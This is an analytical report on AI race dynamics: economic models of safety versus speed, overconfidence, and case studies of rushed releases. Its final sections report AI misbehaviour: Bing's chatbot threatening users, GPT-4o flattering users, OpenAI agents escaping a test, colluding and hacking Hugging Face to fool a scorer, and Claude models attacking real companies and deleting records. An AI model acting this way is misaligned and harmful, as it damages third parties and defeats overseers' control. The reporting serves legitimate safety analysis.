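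Restraint is more feasible in other models. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which two sides can cooperate stably if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. The two sides choose before the race begins, so they prevent the catastrophe if both hold back. Timing also matters within a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that evenly matched firms may both pause while capability is only slightly ahead of safety. The models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can still change what the other side does.

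#### Sharing the prize

If developers race because of the prize, sharing it should help. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. They use Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the promise works by reducing enmity, because developers mind losing less when the winner keeps less.

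In the earlier case, enmity was 0.5 and the lead was 0.2. If developers pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, their effective enmity halves and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If they consider a donation to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk falls only to 36%. A company would therefore have more reason to be careful if it had a say in where the money went.

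In Tan's model, the second-placed side would have to receive about 49% of the prize, with the numbers above, before the race matched the two sides' joint interests. Tan also considers making each side deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice what each side would lose in a catastrophe, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments.

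Enforcement is a serious problem for both schemes. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with enormous AI profits might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that firms have good reason to find a way to make credible promises because they would benefit so much from them, but such a way may not exist.

### How much a common rule could change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify two separate reasons for haste. Developers want the commercial prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, three equal developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research during the takeoff period.

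Gan asks how much safety a month of delay must bring before a developer will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazards added up over the takeoff period. If one rule covered all three developers, the prize would go to one of them whatever their common speed, so they would accept any extra month that lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. That is simply the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the benefits a month later. A racing developer requires a reduction of at least

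$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

N is the number of developers and r is the discount rate. The Greek letter κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. The discount rate gets multiplied by N because a developer counts only one Nth of the danger from its own work. The other term is the pull of the prize. With Gan's numbers,

$$3(0.0025)+0.075(2)(0.5)=0.0825.$$

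A racing developer will therefore accept a month of delay only if it adds about 33 times as much safety. The table shows what happens under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Developers choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
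| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then sets the effect of a head start at whatever value makes that choice rational. Gan also assumes that there are three developers, that the prize is half of the industry's value, and that computing power doubles every six months. The figures for the other arrangements follow from these inputs, so they can't be more reliable than the inputs are.

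The benefits of delay depend heavily on how much safety research achieves. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan derives this figure from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that government risk limits would reduce the 75% to about 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only lengthen the time people were exposed to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the developers.

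In the 69-month result, the common rule would have developers use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. AI still improves because their computing power doubles more than eleven times, to nearly 3,000 times its starting level. It's hard to believe that companies could find the money, chips and electricity for this while their models barely improved. The 12-month limit gives a more modest result of 47%, but it does not require such growth for so long.

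The share of the extra risk that comes from the prize for speed is uncertain, even within the model. If Gan removes the prize first, this closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger from its own work, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two motives multiply each other, so there is no unique way to divide the extra risk between them. Averaging the two orders gives the prize a 65% share, which falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

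#### When only one developer holds back

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. It would be well worth having, but the cautious developer would have to give up much of its chance at the prize to bring it about.

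Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model competitors respond to a convincing commitment to safety by slowing down. Gan finds that when one developer holds back slightly, rivals tend to slow a little if the prize is large compared with what each developer has anyway, and to speed up if it is smaller. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases, which is a good reason not to rely on either answer.

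Devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk, but racing developers offset part of the benefit by being less cautious elsewhere. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 25% for every developer, those that are racing increase capability research to 75%. Risk falls to about 54%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would bring it down to 4%. For similar reasons, Gan expects audits without a speed limit, as in the White House Accord, to leave the incentive to race unchanged.

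Gan's other, less intuitive remedy is for every developer to publish its capability findings at once. None could then get ahead by doing more research, so they would all slow to the coordinated pace. This goes further than publishing an evaluation, which shows rivals that they are behind but doesn't help them catch up. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some results private, and developers in other countries would benefit too. Partial disclosure could therefore lose much of the benefit while still spreading dangerous capabilities.

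### When companies wait too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may lead companies to hold back rather than hurry, in the hope that a rival will take the first risk.

In the model, two companies can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and deploy later. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, while private tests may miss a fault. The companies use similar methods, so one company's failure is evidence about the other's product. The company that deploys first keeps a larger share of the market.

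Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its maker 300 before the maker can withdraw it. The two companies' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 35% chance that they are unsafe. Private tests catch 75% of unsafe systems, and a company that deploys first keeps 60% of the market if its rival enters later. Under the model's formulas, a company that deploys alone expects to lose 1, while the rival that waits and watches expects to gain 26. If both wait, each expects to gain 9.5. Neither therefore wants to go first, even though their combined expected gain is 25 if one does and only 19 if both wait.

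Changing two of the numbers produces a race. If private tests catch every fault and the pioneer keeps 90% of the market, each company expects 32.5 when both wait and 12.5 when both deploy early. But a company that waits while its rival deploys expects only 6.5. If each fears that the other is about to deploy, both will deploy, even though each would be better off if both waited. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

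In this example, a believable promise may be enough to stop the race, because neither company gains by deploying early if it trusts the other to wait. The same promise would fail in Gan's model, where each developer gains by speeding up even when it is sure the others will go slowly. Whether rivals need only reassurance or an enforceable rule therefore depends on how much they gain by going first, which is one of the most useful things a negotiator could know about the industry.

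The finding about excessive waiting applies best to ordinary products. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty customer-service agent, but not for an AI that has escaped control, because rivals may never get to use what they have learned. A wait that is too long for the companies may also still be right for everyone else. When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues usually find it best for neither company to deploy early.

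### What the models leave out

A model in which clear-headed rivals race shows that a race doesn't require overconfidence. It doesn't show that the people running AI companies are clear-headed, since a leader who wrongly believed the system was safe might choose the same small safety budget as one who knew the danger and felt trapped.

The models also represent safety mainly as something that slows developers down or costs them money. That is accurate for a long test before release, but less so for work that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably, because customers will pay for that. If much of alignment research also produced better products, competition would encourage some of it. Companies might still neglect the risk of rare catastrophic failures, which customers can't easily see and wouldn't pay much extra to reduce.

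Each developer in the models acts as a single person with a fixed goal. In a real company, employees may resign and investors may disagree, and a government can order a product off the market, as Washington did in June 2026. The developers in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period, so they can't start fast and become cautious when their AI systems begin to behave dangerously. Allowing them to change course could make the race safer, or it could tempt them to delay caution until it is too late.

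Most importantly, nobody has measured enmity or how much a small lead affects who reaches AGI first. Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies almost no safety when rivals are nearly level and care greatly about winning, yet Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. Perhaps these companies care too little about who wins for the formula's result to apply, or perhaps the measures are a small enough burden that companies can keep them while competing. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well such measures work in the long term, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

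## What overconfidence adds

In the models so far, developers judge their situation accurately. Real developers may overrate the safety of their own systems, their odds of winning, or the progress and hostility of their rivals. These errors have different effects on the decision to race, and overrating a rival can even lead a developer to stay out.

### How each error changes the decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to race a rival that will carry on regardless. Its choice makes a difference only if it wins, so it should race when

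$$w\,(A-B)>k.$$

Here w is its chance of winning, A is the expected value of winning, B is the expected value of letting the rival win, and k is the cost of racing.

Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the developer, a rival's safe win is worth 50, and a disaster is worth −100 no matter who causes it. The developer's system has a 70% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 80% chance, so A is 40 and B is 20. With a 30% chance of winning, the developer expects to gain 6 by racing. If racing costs 10, it should stay out. The table shows what happens if the developer gets one of these facts wrong.

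| What the developer believes | Expected gain before costs | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| The truth | 6 | Stay out |
| Its own system is 90% safe | 18 | Race |
| Its chance of winning is 60% | 12 | Race |
| The rival's system is only 60% safe | 15 | Race |
| The rival is so hostile that its safe win is worth 0 | 18 | Race |
| The rival is so far ahead that the chance of winning is 10% | 2 | Stay out |

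A developer's overconfidence in the safety of its own system is especially harmful because it gives the developer less reason to keep working on safety. Overrating the odds of winning leads to a race only if winning is worthwhile. If the developer knew that its system had only a 50% chance of being safe, A would be 0, and it would do better to let the rival win, however good its own chances of winning were.

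Overestimating a rival's progress discourages the developer in the table, but it can make a leader hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who thinks its lead is half its true size may take only half the precautions. Americans who feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s made a similar mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make about AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Two countries could therefore each conclude that they had a good chance of winning a war.

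### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if developers are not overconfident on average, the most optimistic of them can decide for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One of them, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

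The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

If each of N developers has an independent chance p of judging an unsafe system safe, the chance that at least one proceeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If five developers each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them releases the unsafe system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

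Real judgements are probably correlated, because developers use similar methods and read the same research. Suppose all five rely on the same safety test half the time and reach the same verdict, and judge independently the rest of the time. The chance that somebody proceeds falls to 25%, because there are fewer separate opportunities to make the mistake. But correlation also makes it more likely that most of them will be wrong at the same time.

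| How often the five share one judgement | At least one judges the system safe | A majority judges it safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

A majority vote would therefore protect very well against independent errors but not at all against a mistake that everyone shares. The table also assumes that each developer has a 10% chance of error. If commercial pressure raised that chance to 20% for all of them, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one proceeds would be 67%.

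Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as one remedy. Another is for each party to require a margin of safety before acting, because its decision changes the outcome only if it is more optimistic than everyone else. In one of their examples, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, two parties should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54. With four parties, the threshold rises to 1. A developer that learns that four competent rivals have declined to release a similar system should likewise consider whether they noticed a problem it missed.

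Bostrom and colleagues also mention another weakness of a vote among developers, which is that it favours going ahead. People who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so they would have no vote. Someone who thinks nobody can make AGI safe, for example, is unlikely to found a company to build it.

The curse can also prevent a pause. If a pause requires all five developers to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause will fail 41% of the time.

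*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have deferred too much to authority, in which case some extra boldness helped. The objection is weaker for AGI. A few great successes could make up for many failed experiments because societies survived the failures, but they might not survive a failure with AGI.

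Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. AI companies also make money by going ahead, so a company might release a system that it correctly judged to be bad for the world. The unilateralist's curse therefore adds to the incentives to race, but it is hard to tell from a release alone which of the two caused it.

### Who chooses to compete

In a 1999 experiment on overconfidence, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and the others lost $10 each, so the entrants lost money as a group if more than five of them got no share. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or trivia in others.

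More players entered when skill counted, and the effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. *Overconfidence*, an online introduction to the subject, explains that these players seem to have overlooked that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled. Camerer and Lovallo call this "reference group neglect". The founders of AI companies could make the same mistake if they compared themselves with ordinary engineers instead of with the other people confident enough to found an AI company.

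Entrepreneurs in other industries also rate their own chances highly. In a 1988 survey by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had such good odds.

These findings may not apply to AGI, for two reasons. First, people may enter a business because they like taking uncertain bets in a field where they feel competent, even if they judge their chances correctly. Second, in a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues, too many people entered when the market looked easy, but too few entered when it looked hard. Most people would call building safe AGI hard, which ought to discourage entry, although a founder who had already built several successful models might disagree that it is hard.

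### How far rivals go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms, each of which improves its technology until it chooses to stop for good. A firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears only when both firms have stopped. At each moment, a firm weighs the percentage gain in profits from further progress against the hazard it would face by continuing.

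If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and both know that they are rational, the more advanced technology always ends up at least as advanced as a monopolist would make it, and no more advanced than a firm would make it if it wrongly treated its rival's technology as frozen at its current level. Such a firm overrates the profit from going further because it expects every improvement to put it further ahead.

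In one example that measures technology by time spent racing, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a floor of about 1.9 and a ceiling of about 3.5. The hazard is nearly twice as high at the ceiling as at the floor.

Rational firms can reach the ceiling without making the mistake that defines it. If falling behind is bad enough, neither firm will stop before the ceiling. Once there, each can safely stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. This kind of overconfidence may therefore not make a race go any further, since competition alone can take it just as far.

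Fudenberg and Koh find that two other forces can carry the race past the ceiling. One is delay in noticing that a rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues, so each firm would prefer the other to stop first. If detection is fast, the firms overshoot the ceiling roughly in proportion to the delay. If it is very slow, two rational firms may race until disaster strikes. In their worked example, this can happen only if the average delay is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster.

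The other force is doubt about whether the rival will ever stop. A rational firm may keep going because it fears that its rival is irrational and would not follow if it stopped. Using the same example with an average detection delay of two time units, the formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
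- Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 17%, perpetual racing becomes less likely. At 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time.

The thresholds are low because the example makes continuing very dangerous compared with the profit it brings. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need more trust. Faster detection doesn't always help. At a trust level of about 8%, firms with an average detection delay of three time units could agree to stop together. Cutting the delay to one unit would make that agreement fail, because each firm would lose little by waiting to see whether the other had really stopped. Stopping first would be worthwhile only if the delay fell below about 0.6 units.

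The danger from doubt therefore resembles excessive fear of a rival more than overconfidence. If two cautious firms each believe the other is reckless, they may race as if both were. Hassabis and Amodei may be in something like this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. But Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, so even accurate beliefs about each other might not be enough for them to stop.

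### A race in which players know the risks

If a race required overconfidence, people who knew the risks should be reluctant to take them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose either Safe or Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. The player who went furthest won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the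 player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe. The rival's choice may not have caused this difference, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

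The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind went with lower estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

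Many Unsafe choices also made financial sense. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win with only a 10% risk of losing everything. That player could expect about 99, compared with 59 for each player if both always chose Safe. Players could see their accumulated risk, which left little room for overconfidence about safety, yet they still took risks. The experiment therefore supports the view that incentives alone can produce a race. It can't establish whether AI executives are overconfident, because executives, unlike the players, can't see the true risk. The players also risked only their own money, whereas an AI company could harm everyone.

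### Leaders who expect danger and build anyway

The developers' own estimates of the risk are some of the best evidence against overconfidence as the main cause, because people who were certain their work was safe would not give such estimates. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei, at a conference in September 2025, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Musk, who founded xAI, has put the risk of destruction as high as 20%. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave odds above 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next decade.

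Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn the public. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If so, their public estimates may be lower than their private ones. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that others suspected Anthropic of "fear marketing", or calling its product dangerous to make it sound powerful, because the company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

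The numbers are also rough. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates ranging from close to zero, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by "doom". Amodei's 25%, for instance, may not refer to extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate. These figures can't support precise calculations, but they do show that many leading developers think the danger is serious.

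They could still be overconfident, since an estimate of 25% is too optimistic if the true risk is 60%. A developer may also accept that AGI is dangerous but overrate its own ability compared with its rivals'. In the earlier example, a developer that thinks its own system has a 25% chance of causing a disaster will still race, because it puts the chance at 30% for its rival's system. Every developer can accept the danger and still think it is the most careful, but at most one of them is right.

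Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is optimistic for another reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounts an interview in which he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally and prevent a catastrophe as the risk rises. His optimism could prove overconfident even if Google judges its own systems perfectly, because it depends on other people noticing the danger in time and agreeing on what to do.

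### Confidence about capability

AI executives have a fairly good record of predicting what their products will soon be able to do, though critics often suspect them of exaggerating. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

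Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

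A few aggressive forecasts did turn out too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described unusually rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, its co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd, including more recent data, estimates 70–90%. Even these forecasters were closer than people who expected little to happen.

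Accurate forecasts of capability are weak evidence that developers judge safety well. A developer finds out within months whether a model has reached the predicted score, and can correct its next forecast. But a belief that a system will not cause a catastrophe may look right for years and be proved wrong only when one happens, too late to learn from the mistake. Success at predicting capability could even make leaders too confident in their judgement about safety.

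Todd's comparison also weakens one excuse for neglecting safety, that the pace of progress surprised company leaders. They mostly expected capabilities to arrive even sooner than they did, so they had reason to prepare. Governments and the public can more plausibly say they were surprised, since their expectations were probably closer to those of the slower forecasters.

### How much of the race it explains

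Overconfidence probably isn't the main reason the race exists. Leading developers acknowledge serious danger, and in both the models and the experiment, people race even when they know the risks. In the example at the start of this section, if the cost of racing were 5 instead of 10, the developer would race even if it made no errors.

Overconfidence is more likely to affect who takes the greatest risks, and when, than to cause the race. When a decision is close, slightly too much faith in a safety test can change it, and the unilateralist's curse means that only one developer has to make this mistake. Overconfidence could therefore cause a disaster even if it did little to cause the race.

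Nobody can yet say how much of the race overconfidence explains. Its effect depends on incentives, because a false belief that a system is safe matters more when releasing the system is profitable. Researchers could learn more by asking developers to estimate the risk from their own systems and from each rival's separately. If most developers rated themselves safer than average, that would be better evidence of overconfidence than any single estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

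## Harm from rushed systems, and whether waiting would have prevented it

Haste matters only if it leads to harm that more time would have prevented. Rushing doesn't always hurt anyone, and careful companies also have accidents. The questions for each case below are therefore what the developer rushed, what went wrong, whether anyone could have found the fault beforehand, how long that would have taken, and who was harmed.

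Hindsight can make faults look easier to find than they were. After a failure, it is obvious which test would have caught the fault, but the developer had to choose among many possible tests without knowing what to look for. The case against a developer is stronger if it ignored a warning at the time or skipped a check it knew how to run.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a rival. In long conversations the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for users. It threatened a student who had published its confidential instructions, and it urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, which largely stopped this behavior.

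A few days of long test conversations would probably have exposed the fault. Microsoft also had warnings. People trying the Bing chatbot in India had complained about its rudeness in late 2022, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had advised Microsoft not to rush. Bing is a fairly clear case of harm from haste, but the harm was slight, as some users had an unpleasant conversation and Microsoft was somewhat embarrassed.

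### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, long the standard model in ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

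Those tests checked for dangers such as help with making weapons. The faults that later caused problems for OpenAI concerned how the model responded to lonely or troubled people, so a few more weeks of the same tests might not have revealed them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to go with the favourable results. It had no release test for flattery, although researchers had published such tests by 2023. Running one would have taken days, but OpenAI's account describes a misjudgement and does not mention a deadline.

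#### The lawsuits

Complaints about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes their argument that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations, because it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, OpenAI could have made the product safer with little delay. Fortune (2025) reported another suit, in which the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself.

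The court cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last for years. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

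State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight others on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Texas has since sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Some newer claims concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

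All of these are allegations, and it will be hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people, some of whom would have harmed themselves whatever ChatGPT wrote. But with so many people at risk, even a small flaw in how the model responds could affect many of them. If the cases go to trial, internal documents may show how much testing OpenAI skipped and whether anyone at the company had warned about these dangers.

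### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was using puzzles to measure the agents' hacking ability and had reduced the usual safeguards to see what they could do without them. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack.

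OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents were involved.

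Many of the agents were working on puzzles that had no solution. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 puzzles had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the puzzles the agents discussed with one another. The test's creators had already warned that some puzzles might be impossible.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up answers. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked in order to fool it. They had found a way to work out the right answers but expected the program to check how they had done so. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

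Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. OpenAI's technical report describes agents running their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copying four private collections of code and obtaining some internal data. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and into OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

#### The missed warnings

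OpenAI had several opportunities to prevent the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---:|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 6 weeks |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal system, and shut the system down | 6 days |
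| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | 4 days |
| 11 July | Agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers | – |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026). On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led to its own investigation, and it connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI fixed the technical weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests two days after the breach. The leaders who handled the breach did not understand that the agents had been communicating. The restart looks hasty after such a serious breach, but METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so no outsider has established whether pressure to finish the tests contributed. Poor communication between teams would explain the restart just as well. In that case, a longer break would have helped only if somebody had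 used it to ask what the other team had seen in May.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have caught the agents. It was using them to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after its researchers had improved the monitors with the attack in mind, so the ones available in early July might have done worse. Still, OpenAI only had to extend a method it already used. By 26 August, about five weeks after discovering the attack, it required such monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools.

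The agents' tendency to cheat would have taken longer to fix. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round restrictions, and the behaviour became more common as training went on. OpenAI has studied this problem, known as reward hacking, for a decade. It says it fixes the vast majority of the cases it sees, but that some still get through. A slower developer using the same training methods would have faced the same problem.

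### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It started on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. In every case Anthropic had told its model, a version of Claude, that the test was a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

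Anthropic's models did this damage:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company.
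- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The organisations Anthropic reached after the July search had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that it or its partner could have checked every internet connection before the tests, monitored the tests as they ran, or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. If Anthropic had found the January incident at the time, it could have closed the connection before the other three incidents happened. But its first search in July missed the January records, so an earlier search might have missed them too.

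In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it was more worried. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept going in most reruns.

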